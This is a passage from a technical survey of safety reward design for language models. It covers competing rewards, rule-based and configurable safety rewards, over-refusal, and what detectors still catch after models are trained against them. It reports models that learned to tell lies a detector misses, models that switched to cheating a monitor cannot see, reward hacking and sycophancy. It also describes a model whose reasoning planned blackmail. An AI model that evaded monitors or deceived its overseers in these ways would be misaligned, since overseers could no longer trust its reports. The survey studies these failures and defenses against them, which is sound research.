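SEAR, from June 2026, keeps the two kinds of prompt but adds an unusual reward for the reasoning. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that safety-trained models often decide to refuse as soon as a request looks suspicious, and that their reasoning only confirms the decision. When they gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts, the reasoning rarely became harmful, and when it did, the answer tended to as well. They wanted a model that could think through a harmful reading of a request and still return to a safe answer. Such a model might recognise more often that an ambiguous request is innocent.

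On harmful prompts, one moderation score provides both rewards. If m(t) and m(y) are the highest category scores that the Moderation API gives to the reasoning and the answer, then

reward for the reasoning = min(m(t), 0.3)
reward for the answer = 1 − m(y)

The reward for the reasoning rises with its harmfulness, up to a limit of 0.3, while the reward for the answer rises with its safety. On harmless prompts, the reward averages the scores of a general reward model and a language model that rates how strongly the response refuses.

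The first attempt added the two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole response. The answers soon became safe, after which the reasoning reward dominated training. The reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then trained only on responses whose answers were not yet fully safe, but this made the reasoning less harmful. Their final method applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the answer reward only to the answer. The reasoning became moderately more harmful and the answers stayed safe.

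Training with opposing rewards is unstable, so Kim and Kumar averaged the parameters of four separately trained models. They did the same for the comparison models, which had the same starting model and training data. The score combines D, the share of attacks that a model resists, with C, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answers:

score = √((D² + C²) / 2)

| Model | Parameters | Score |
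|---|---|---|
| SEAR | 1.5 billion | 0.930 |
| Both rewards, applied to the whole response | 1.5 billion | 0.910 |
| TARS | 7 billion | 0.909 |
| Answer reward only (a reproduction of TARS) | 1.5 billion | 0.892 |

The comparison between the models at 0.930 and 0.892 is the most informative because they differ mainly in the reward. About half of the improvement comes from rewarding harmful reasoning at all, and the other half from applying each reward to its own part of the response. However, each method has only one averaged model, so chance could account for some of these differences.

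The score is also a poor measure of over-refusal. A model that refuses everything has D = 1 and C = 0, which gives 0.71. A score of 0.930 could mean that a model resists 93% of attacks and answers 93% of harmless requests, or that it resists all attacks and answers only 85% of harmless requests. The arithmetic mean would penalise refusals more heavily, giving these two models 0.93 and 0.925 and the model that refuses everything 0.5.

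In another test, Kim and Kumar replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text and measured the safety of the final answers on two sets of harmful prompts. SEAR scored 0.901 and 0.815, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the model trained with the answer reward only. Qwen3-32B, which is about 20 times larger but had none of this training, scored 0.752 and 0.659. The Moderation API provided both these scores and the training reward, so this test lacks the Qwen Team's safeguard. Some of SEAR's improvement may not appear when a different detector scores the answers.

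SEAR takes the opposite approach to reasoning from the Qwen Team, which penalises any reasoning that its classifier labels unsafe. In one of SEAR's published examples, the model plans blackmail in some detail before declining to help. Kim and Kumar care mainly about the final answer, but an application using such a model would have to filter the reasoning or hide it from users.

### Evidence from larger models

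Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and so need less protection against over-refusal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, gives some evidence for this. Reflection's safety training combined harmful, harmless and borderline prompts, and a judge took the type of prompt into account. Using a larger model with the same training nearly halved over-refusals, but the larger model was also worse at refusing harmful requests.

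Mixing the prompts didn't remove the trade-off either. During reinforcement learning, Beam's safety model became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests, in relative terms, and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. A later training stage reversed much of this, making the model 4.4% worse at refusing harmful requests and 9.9% better at answering harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before it, the two stages together made the model about 3.5% better at refusing harmful requests and about 1.6% worse at answering harmless ones.

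## Training experiments with written rules and graded safety scores

When the Qwen Team used a safe/unsafe verdict as the reward, its chatbot learned to refuse because refusals earned the same reward as useful safe answers. Developers can reward the two differently by changing how they build the reward from the content policy. OpenAI broke a policy into small yes-or-no questions in 2024, and in 2025 it multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score. In 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Meta trained a reward model that takes the policy as part of its input.

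### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues developed Rule-Based Rewards at OpenAI after finding problems with human preference data. Some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

The method starts from two sets of written rules. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy sets the right kind of response. Someone who asks for malware should get a brief refusal, someone who wants to harm themselves should get an empathetic refusal, and someone who wants hateful text classified should get a full answer.

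Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions than when they rate an answer against all these rules at once, so they wrote propositions, short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model called the grader judges one proposition at a time, and φ is the probability it gives to "yes". The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged about 94% of propositions correctly, compared with 75% for the next largest.

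The total reward adds these numbers to the score of an ordinary reward model, trained only on comparisons of helpfulness:

R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_N φ_N(x, y)

N is between 18 and 23, depending on the kind of response the prompt calls for. To fit the weights w, the team had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a forbidden request these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The written rules determine their order, and the fitting minimises

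max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

This loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the other. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Suppose a user asks for malware and the weights are +1 for refusing, −1.5 for criticising the user and −4 for forbidden content. The table shows invented scores for three answers.

| Answer | R_helpful | Refuses | Criticises user | Forbidden content | R_total |
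|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 | −1.9 |

The helpfulness model alone scores the malware highest, and its loss against the brief refusal is 2.5. With the rules added, each answer scores more than 1 above the next, so the loss is zero and the two refusals get different scores.

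The fitting only compares answers to the same prompt, so the total has no common zero across prompts and would make a poor filter. When Mu and colleagues plotted rewards for many prompts together, they first subtracted the score of each prompt's ideal answer. The individual propositions can serve as detectors, unlike their weighted sum, because the grader estimates the probability that each one is true of a single text. For part of their evaluation, the researchers turned these probabilities into verdicts, using thresholds tuned on the hand-labelled answers.

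ModAPI, the separate moderation model that selected the safety-relevant training prompts, also helped check the synthetic answers. Automatic labels determined which kind of response each prompt needed. People agreed with 90% of the labels that called for a brief refusal and 85% of those that called for a full answer. The label determines which propositions count as good, so if a harmless prompt is labeled for a brief refusal, training rewards the model for refusing it.

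### What the F1 of 97.1 measures

Mu and colleagues compared three models, each trained with a different reward. Researchers on the team who knew the policies well judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
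| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

This F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it measures the trained model's balance of safety and helpfulness, not the graders' accuracy. The rule-based model scored higher than the one trained on human ratings because it refused far fewer harmless requests, although it gave some unsafe answers and the other model gave none.

The model without safety training scored 95.8, also higher than the model trained on human ratings and within the margin of error of the rule-based model's score. Its score was this high because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. If the safety rate covers all 353 prompts, as its standard error suggests, the model without safety training gave about 22 unsafe answers and the rule-based model about 10. If all of these answers were to the 70 prompts that called for a refusal, the model without safety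 training would have failed on about 32% of those prompts and the rule-based model on about 14%.

The benefit of safety training is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Depending on which of three detectors judged the answers, 69% to 86% were safe without safety training, 95% to 96% after training with the rules, and about 99% or more after training with human ratings.

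The graders classified 31% of the untrained model's answers to these prompts as unsafe, while Llama Guard 2, an outside guard model, flagged only 14%. After training with the rules, the graders classified 4.0% as unsafe and Llama Guard 2 flagged 4.8%. The order also reversed for the model trained on human ratings (0.2% and 1.2%), which had never received a reward from the graders. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the rule-based model learned to fool the graders, though its training may still have mainly removed the kinds of unsafe answers they detect.

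The human ratings may also be able to produce better results than 91.7. The first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the preference data included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team then replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal and trained the model again. The published figures come from this second attempt, and another round of corrections might have narrowed the gap. The advantage of the rules is that the grader penalises an unnecessary refusal as soon as one appears in training, even if the data contained no such example.

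Rules can also correct a reward model that encourages refusals. In tests on a smaller model, adding rules to the reward model trained on human ratings reduced over-refusals by about 16 percentage points.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards for GPT-4 and went further with safe-completions for GPT-5, according to its *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. Under the older method, the kind of request determined whether the model should refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in the paper of that title, argue that this makes the wording of the request too important. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework charge from a distance. It gave full calculations when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

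Safe-completion training starts with example answers in three forms: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer to a safety-related prompt, and the reward is the product of their scores:

reward = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully follows the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting a useful alternative. Both reward models receive only the prompt and the final answer, so neither scores the model's written reasoning.

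The table gives invented scores for three answers to the firework request and compares the product with two simpler rewards.

| Answer | h | s | Verdict only | Sum (h + s) | Product (h · s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ignition instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| General advice and the relevant safety standards | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

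A safety verdict alone does not separate the bare refusal from the useful advice. Adding the helpfulness and safety scores does, but the dangerous instructions then score almost as high as the refusal. Multiplying the scores gives any response with a safety score of zero a total of zero, however helpful it is, and gives a bare refusal a low score.

Intermediate safety scores are harder to set. Suppose a more detailed answer has h = 0.9 and the safety model scores it as borderline. It earns more than the general advice if 0.9 · s > 0.6, which means s must be above about 0.67. If the safety model gives borderline violations 0.7, training will favour them over the general advice, even though a moderation classifier with the same policy might block them. The result of training therefore depends on the scale of s as well as the order in which it ranks answers.

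The product also makes the safety model's mistakes more harmful than they are under a verdict-only reward, where an unsafe answer that the model misses only ties with a safe one. Complete instructions that mistakenly receive s = 1 earn 1.0, while the safe advice earns 0.6, so reinforcement learning would favour the unsafe answer over the best safe one.

OpenAI changed the content policy too. The older policy on illegal activity required the model to refuse requests that sought or resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. It must still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

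### How safe-completions compared with refusal training

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. A language model sorted the prompts by the user's apparent intent. Language models graded the answers, scoring helpfulness from 1 to 4. The average helpfulness score included only safe answers.

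| Apparent intent | Controlled experiment: safety | Controlled experiment: helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking vs o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Unclear (dual-use) | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1.0 | 10 points higher |

The controlled experiment is the better evidence about the method, because the two versions were meant to differ only in their safety training. It supports the claim that safe-completions help most where intent is unclear. But Yuan and colleagues don't specify whether the refusal version followed the old content policy or the new one, so a change in the rules may explain part of the difference in results.

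The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from the grading scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3. Refusal training encourages bare refusals, while safe-completion training encourages refusals that include education or alternatives, so a model could gain a point or more without giving malicious users anything they asked for.

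Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the two models in the controlled experiment were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. The one slight decline in safety in that experiment was on malicious requests about illegal activity, where Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably milder.

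Most of these results depend on automated graders. The safety grader judges answers by the same kind of category-specific policy as the safety reward model, so both could make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, with three to five reviewers per comparison. The reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. Safe-completions also reduced clearly unsafe answers by a third. These are the most convincing results for the method, but they don't cover erotic content, hate speech or personal data.

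OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that results vary between such categories. All the GPT-5 models use safe-completions. Compared with GPT-4o, the faster GPT-5 model gave significantly fewer unsafe answers about illegal activity, which OpenAI attributes to the new training. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's reviewers found that the sexual content violations were of low severity. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what caused either change.

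### A reward model that reads the policy

Jiang and colleagues built a configurable reward model that takes a conversation, its last answer and a written list of forbidden categories. Like gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, it can apply new rules without retraining, but it doesn't write out any reasoning before giving a verdict. It compares the probabilities that its next word will be "safe" or "unsafe", which yields both the verdict and a score from 0 to 1.

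To make the model follow the rules it is given, the researchers varied the rules while leaving the conversations unchanged. For each conversation, a language model invented one category that the answer would violate and another that it would not. Adding the violated category to the rules makes the correct label unsafe, even if the answer was safe before. Removing categories can change the label from unsafe to safe. Because the same answer appears in the training data with different labels, the model has to use the rules to predict the correct one.

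A second set of examples teaches the model to account for how strict a guideline is. For each broad category, such as violence, a language model listed specific kinds of violation, ordered them by severity and wrote guidelines that forbid more or fewer of them. The model being trained then scores the same answer under two guidelines, and should give it a higher safety score under the more lenient one. For example, it might score a battle scene with dead bodies under a strict rule that forbids all graphic violence and a lenient rule that forbids only severed limbs. If the probability of "safe" is 0.1 under the strict rule and 0.8 under the lenient one, the usual pairwise loss on the log-odds is about 0.03. If the probabilities are swapped, the loss is about 3.6.

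Guidelines written by a language model are not always as strict as intended, so the team tested each pair on real conversations. They counted how many of the conversations that a classifier flagged under the lenient guideline it also flagged under the strict one. They kept the pair only if they could be 95% confident that the true share flagged under both was above 95%. This requires at least 59 conversations flagged under the lenient guideline, even if the classifier also flags all of them under the strict one. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the remaining pairs and found that 85 had the intended order of strictness.

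Jiang and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are safe. Calibration gives a score the same meaning on every prompt, which a moderation threshold requires. But it doesn't guarantee graded feedback, because a classifier that was always right and always certain would be perfectly calibrated and still output only 0 and 1. The strictness examples are meant to provide the gradation by linking the score to how severe a violation is.

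The researchers tested the model as a detector on four sets of labelled answers, and the table shows its F1 scores. The model had trained on other examples from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, while CoSApien and DynaBench contain policies it had not seen.

| Detector | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.9 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2 | 91.2 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
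| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 93.1 | 93.5 | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.3 | 95.3 | 85.9 | 66.4 |
| Configurable reward model | 91.1 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 75.8 |

The clearest improvement is on CoSApien, where a version trained without the invented categories scored only 81.5. CoSApien has 200 examples, which is a small sample, but DynaBench also shows an improvement. The detector was also better calibrated than the others on CoSApien, with an average error of 0.076 compared with at least 0.156.

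The model still applies general safety norms to content that the policy it reads doesn't cover. It flagged 84% of answers that violated a single category when the policy listed that category, about 72% when the category was deleted, and about 14% when it was replaced with a rule allowing the content. Developers who want to permit something therefore need to say so explicitly in the policy.

### Training on the configurable score

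Jiang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow five CoSApien policies, including one for game developers and one for public prosecutors. As in safe-completions, the reward was safety multiplied by helpfulness. They tried three sources for the safety score and trained both offline, on answers generated in advance, and online, with the model generating new answers during training. The results are averaged over the five policies, with safety scored from 0 to 1.

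| Source of the safety score | Offline: safety | Offline: helpfulness | Online: safety | Online: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 4.83 | 0.73 | 4.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.87 | 4.12 | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.88 | 4.30 | 0.81 | 4.80 |

In offline training, the configurable model matched the Llama chatbot on safety and produced more helpful answers. In online training, the answers became much more helpful but were less safe under all five policies than answers trained with the Llama chatbot's score. If the safety figures are shares of safe answers, about 19% of answers were unsafe with the configurable model, compared with 10% with the Llama chatbot.

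Jiang and colleagues rank the methods by the product of safety and helpfulness, and the configurable model comes first everywhere. But this score can rank a much less safe model above a safer one. A model that is safe 80% of the time with a helpfulness of 4.8 would score about 3.84, while one that is safe 95% of the time with a helpfulness of 4.0 would score about 3.80. A service that can't tolerate one unsafe answer in five would choose the safer model.

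The researchers think the Llama chatbot's score made the trained model too cautious, and the trained model's low helpfulness supports this. The difference could also be because online training found answers that the configurable model wrongly scored as safe. The researchers did not study reward hacking in these experiments, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The same policy with a different score

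All these methods draw on the kind of written policy that moderators enforce, but some take more work to update when the policy changes. Developers using Rule-Based Rewards have to write new propositions, tune the grader and refit the weights, while those using the configurable model only need to edit the policy text. Both methods then require another run of reinforcement learning before the trained model's behaviour changes, whereas a moderation classifier that takes its policy as input can apply a new rule to the next message.

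The final reward can't replace the moderation verdict, even when its safety component could, because a low product can mean that an answer is harmful or merely unhelpful. In the firework example, the bare refusal earned 0.1 and the dangerous instructions 0, so a filter that blocked everything below 0.3 would block both. Developers who want one model for both moderation and training have to keep its safety score separate and test it on labelled answers, as Jiang and colleagues did. Yuan and colleagues publish no recall or false positive rate for their safety reward model, so its value as a filter is unknown.

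## What a detector still catches after training against it

Developers who have used a safety score as a reward may still want to use it as a filter. Its value as a filter depends on which unsafe answers the trained model still gives. Researchers have measured this for classifiers of offensive language, lie detectors and monitors that look for cheating on programming tasks, with widely differing results. In one experiment, a monitor's recall fell from 43% to zero. In another, training with an accurate lie detector produced mostly honest models.

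### False alarms after detoxification

In 2021 researchers reduced offensive output, or "toxicity", mainly by filtering. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) tested three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The first removed web pages from the model's training data if Perspective API, a classifier built for online comments, scored them as highly toxic. The second had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt and used another classifier to choose a harmless one. The third steered the model's internal state away from toxic text as it wrote.

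When the unmodified model continued a toxic prompt 25 times, there was an 87% chance that Perspective would score at least one continuation above 0.5 for toxicity. The strictest data filter and the output filter together cut that chance to 8%. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic on average, so the improvement was real.

As the filtering became stronger, raters judged a smaller share of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be toxic. After the strongest measures, most of these high scores were false positives. Many involved words for identity groups. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

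A decline like this can happen even if the classifier is as good as before, because precision falls as unsafe text becomes rarer. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, cutting the unsafe texts from 100 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000 lowers precision from 64% to 14%. A growing share of false alarms is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to evade the classifier, but it does mean further training on the score would mostly push the model away from harmless text. The false-positive analysis covers only text with high scores, so it doesn't measure how much toxic text the classifier missed.

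Filtering disadvantaged marginalised groups. The unmodified model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but models trained on filtered data did worse on text about women. Their predictions also worsened more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for African-American English than for White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also reports worse continuations when the prompt is in African-American English.

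The classifier's bias also distorted the evaluation. Welbl and colleagues had the most strictly filtered model continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective's measure of toxicity was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. Developers who relied on Perspective would have tried to fix a difference that the raters didn't find.

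### Rising scores and falling quality

Reinforcement learning can push a score much further than these filters did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the quality of a language model's answers. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised answers against the smaller models.

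The true reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The results fit two formulas:

choosing the best of n answers: true reward = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data, and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 4 answers gives a true reward of 0.64. The true reward peaks at 1.00 with about 148 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, hardly better than with 4. It falls because the answers with the highest scores are worse than those with somewhat lower scores.

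Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average then has an expected true reward 1 above average, and a higher score always means a better answer on average. The fall requires some other kind of error, such as one that becomes more common among extreme scores.

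Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same point. When the researchers compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the true rewards were similar, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. Selection is therefore not automatically safer than training, at least for single answers. (MacDermott's argument for selection concerns whole models and only a few attempts.)

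Larger reward models and more preference data raised the true reward that optimisation could reach. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same distance from the starting model, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the true reward.

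Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since developed a law that accounts for both the KL divergence and the amount of preference data. Its R² was 97% to 99% in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model again took the place of people, so both studies may miss errors that large and small reward models share.

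These curves are also relevant to systems that use one score twice, first in training and then to choose between answers. DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that can look up evidence on the web, is an early example. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats. They asked people to try to make the chatbot break one rule at a time, then judge whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train a model that predicts whether an answer breaks a given rule. The model's score was part of the reward in reinforcement learning and also helped rerank candidate answers.

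People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, much less often than with the simpler systems tested. Humans judged whether the rule was broken, so the figure doesn't depend on the rule model's errors. This is good evidence that developers can use the same model for both training and reranking and end up with a safer chatbot. But the figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much reranking added after training. The size of that gain would indicate how well the rule model could still tell the trained chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

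Glaese and colleagues also kept updating the rule model. They had people probe each improved version of the chatbot and added the new conversations to the training data for the next rule model, which could then learn from unsafe answers that the previous one had missed. Neel Nanda's worry about detectors that developers keep updating applies here too, but each update included new human judgements.

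### When training with a lie detector produced honest models

Filtering and reranking don't show whether a model learns to behave well or to get past the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this directly at FAR.AI in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, the background says an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened with the app. The truthful answer admits what happened, and the deceptive answer denies it.

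The lie detector is a simple classifier, trained on 5% of the examples, that reads the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers then simulated annotators who prefer lies unless the detector flags them. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these annotators prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. They should prefer a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, not 5% as the paper states. The researchers used these preferences to train the language model, either through a reward model and reinforcement learning or by Direct Preference Optimization, which used only the fixed pairs of answers.

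The reward for lying depends on the detector's recall, t. If the model can't tell which of its lies the detector will catch, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is below the reward for the truth whenever t is above one third. A model that lied indiscriminately would therefore earn less reward than a truthful one, even against a mediocre detector. At a higher recall, lying earns more than the truth only if the model learns to produce mostly lies that the detector misses.

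With reinforcement learning, models learned to lie without being detected when the detector's recall was below about 70%, and over 85% of their answers were deceptive. When recall was above 90%, they were mostly honest. The researchers think this is probably because the training data contains few undetected lies at high recall, so the reward model can't learn what distinguishes them from detected ones. A second type of reward model, which learned from the exact reward values, was better at telling them apart, and training with it required higher recall to produce honest models.

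The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. When the detector's recall was about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. At about 90% recall, the penalty made much less difference. Direct Preference Optimization kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall, whatever the strength of the penalty, probably because the model did not generate new answers during training to be scored by the reward.

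In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting model. Cundy and Gleave's result for the penalty doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they compared models at the end of training, not at equal distances. Their starting model was mostly honest, so a penalty for moving away from it would also keep the trained model honest. Stopping early might have worked just as well.

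The researchers also tested the detector on the trained models' answers. They compared three models on 100 prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were lies.

| Training method | Detector's recall in training | Answers that were lies | Detector's scores after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% | Similar to those of truthful answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the threshold, but many well above those of truthful answers |
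| Direct Preference Optimization | 82% | 15% | Clearly above those of truthful answers |

The second model is the worst outcome, since it lies almost constantly and the detector flags almost nothing. Many of its lies still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would catch them, but it would also produce more false positives. Developers would first have to discover the problem by some other means, because the model would appear honest at the old threshold. Lowering the threshold would work less well for the third model, because most of the flagged answers would be true.

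In the main experiments, simulated expert reviewers checked every flag, so false positives didn't affect the labels. Without that check, a truthful answer that the detector wrongly flags gets the low reward. In a preliminary test without reviewers, results were similar at recalls between 50% and 90%, but deception rose again above 90%, where the detector also made many more false flags. The researchers suggest that these false flags gave the reward model extra information about the detector. A developer who uses a moderation verdict directly as the reward also has no reviewer to correct it, so high recall may not be enough if there are many false positives.

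### Monitors that see only some failures

The lie detector could detect every kind of lie to some extent, but a monitor may miss some kinds of failure completely. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such monitors to compare ways of using them in training.

Their main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model writes a program and can earn the reward by cheating in several ways. The monitor detected every instance of one kind of cheating and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts and used the detectable kind on 2.0%, so the monitor's recall was about 43%. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for every attempt the monitor flagged. The model stopped using the detectable kind but cheated in other ways on about 28% of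 attempts, so the monitor's recall fell to zero.

Without the penalty, the model also learned to cheat, but mostly in the detectable way. The monitor would therefore have been far more useful for evaluating a model that developers hadn't trained against it. Ward and colleagues worked out that a developer who looked only at the reward and the monitor's flags would choose the model trained with the penalty from the comparison models.

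In a second set of experiments, which used a model with 135 million parameters in six simple environments, the researchers left flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. This worked no better, because the undetectable kinds of cheating continued to earn a high reward and the model still learned them.

The researchers' own method, GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from an answer. They add two groups of neurons, called "retain" and "forget", to each layer. If the monitor flags an answer, training updates only the forget group, and otherwise it updates both. The monitor's flags don't change the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding them. During training, the researchers also update the retain group alone on other tasks, so that the model works properly without the forget group. After training, they delete the forget group, hoping this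 removes most of the cheating.

In the arithmetic experiment, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. Afterwards, it cheated in some way, detectable or not, on 1.6% of attempts, and it solved more puzzles than the starting model. The undetectable kinds of cheating never became common, probably because the model was already earning the reward by cheating in the detectable way.

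In the small environments, models trained with GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task. When the researchers lowered the monitor's recall on detectable cheating from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%, GRAFT always led to less cheating than the penalty, but often also to worse task performance. In one environment they swapped the detectable and undetectable kinds of cheating, and the model then cheated about 60% of the time even after the deletion. GRAFT works only if what the forget group learns from flagged answers also covers the unflagged ones, and developers can't confirm this with the same monitor.

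The experiments also don't show how often a penalty destroys a monitor's value in practice. The researchers chose environments in which this happens, used simple rule-based monitors, and trained Qwen3-8B beforehand on examples that made it more likely to try cheating. The penalty might do less damage with a broader classifier or with a model that rarely produces failures the monitor misses.

### Training a second detector to watch the first

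Another approach is to look for exploitation before the main training begins. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against a fixed reward model. One, the Hacker, tries to earn high rewards without being caught. The other, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest attempts. The researchers then freeze it and train a new language model on

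reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much a low probability from the Auditor reduces the reward. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With γ = 2, answers with these probabilities keep about 79% and 4% of their reward. This only works if the rewards are positive. Multiplying a reward of −2 by 0.04 raises it to −0.08, so bad answers would be penalised less when the Auditor gives them a low probability. Preference scores have no natural zero, so developers have to set the scale first.

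The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained" column shows results after the researchers used the Hacker's answers to improve the reward model, without the Auditor. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

| Failure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
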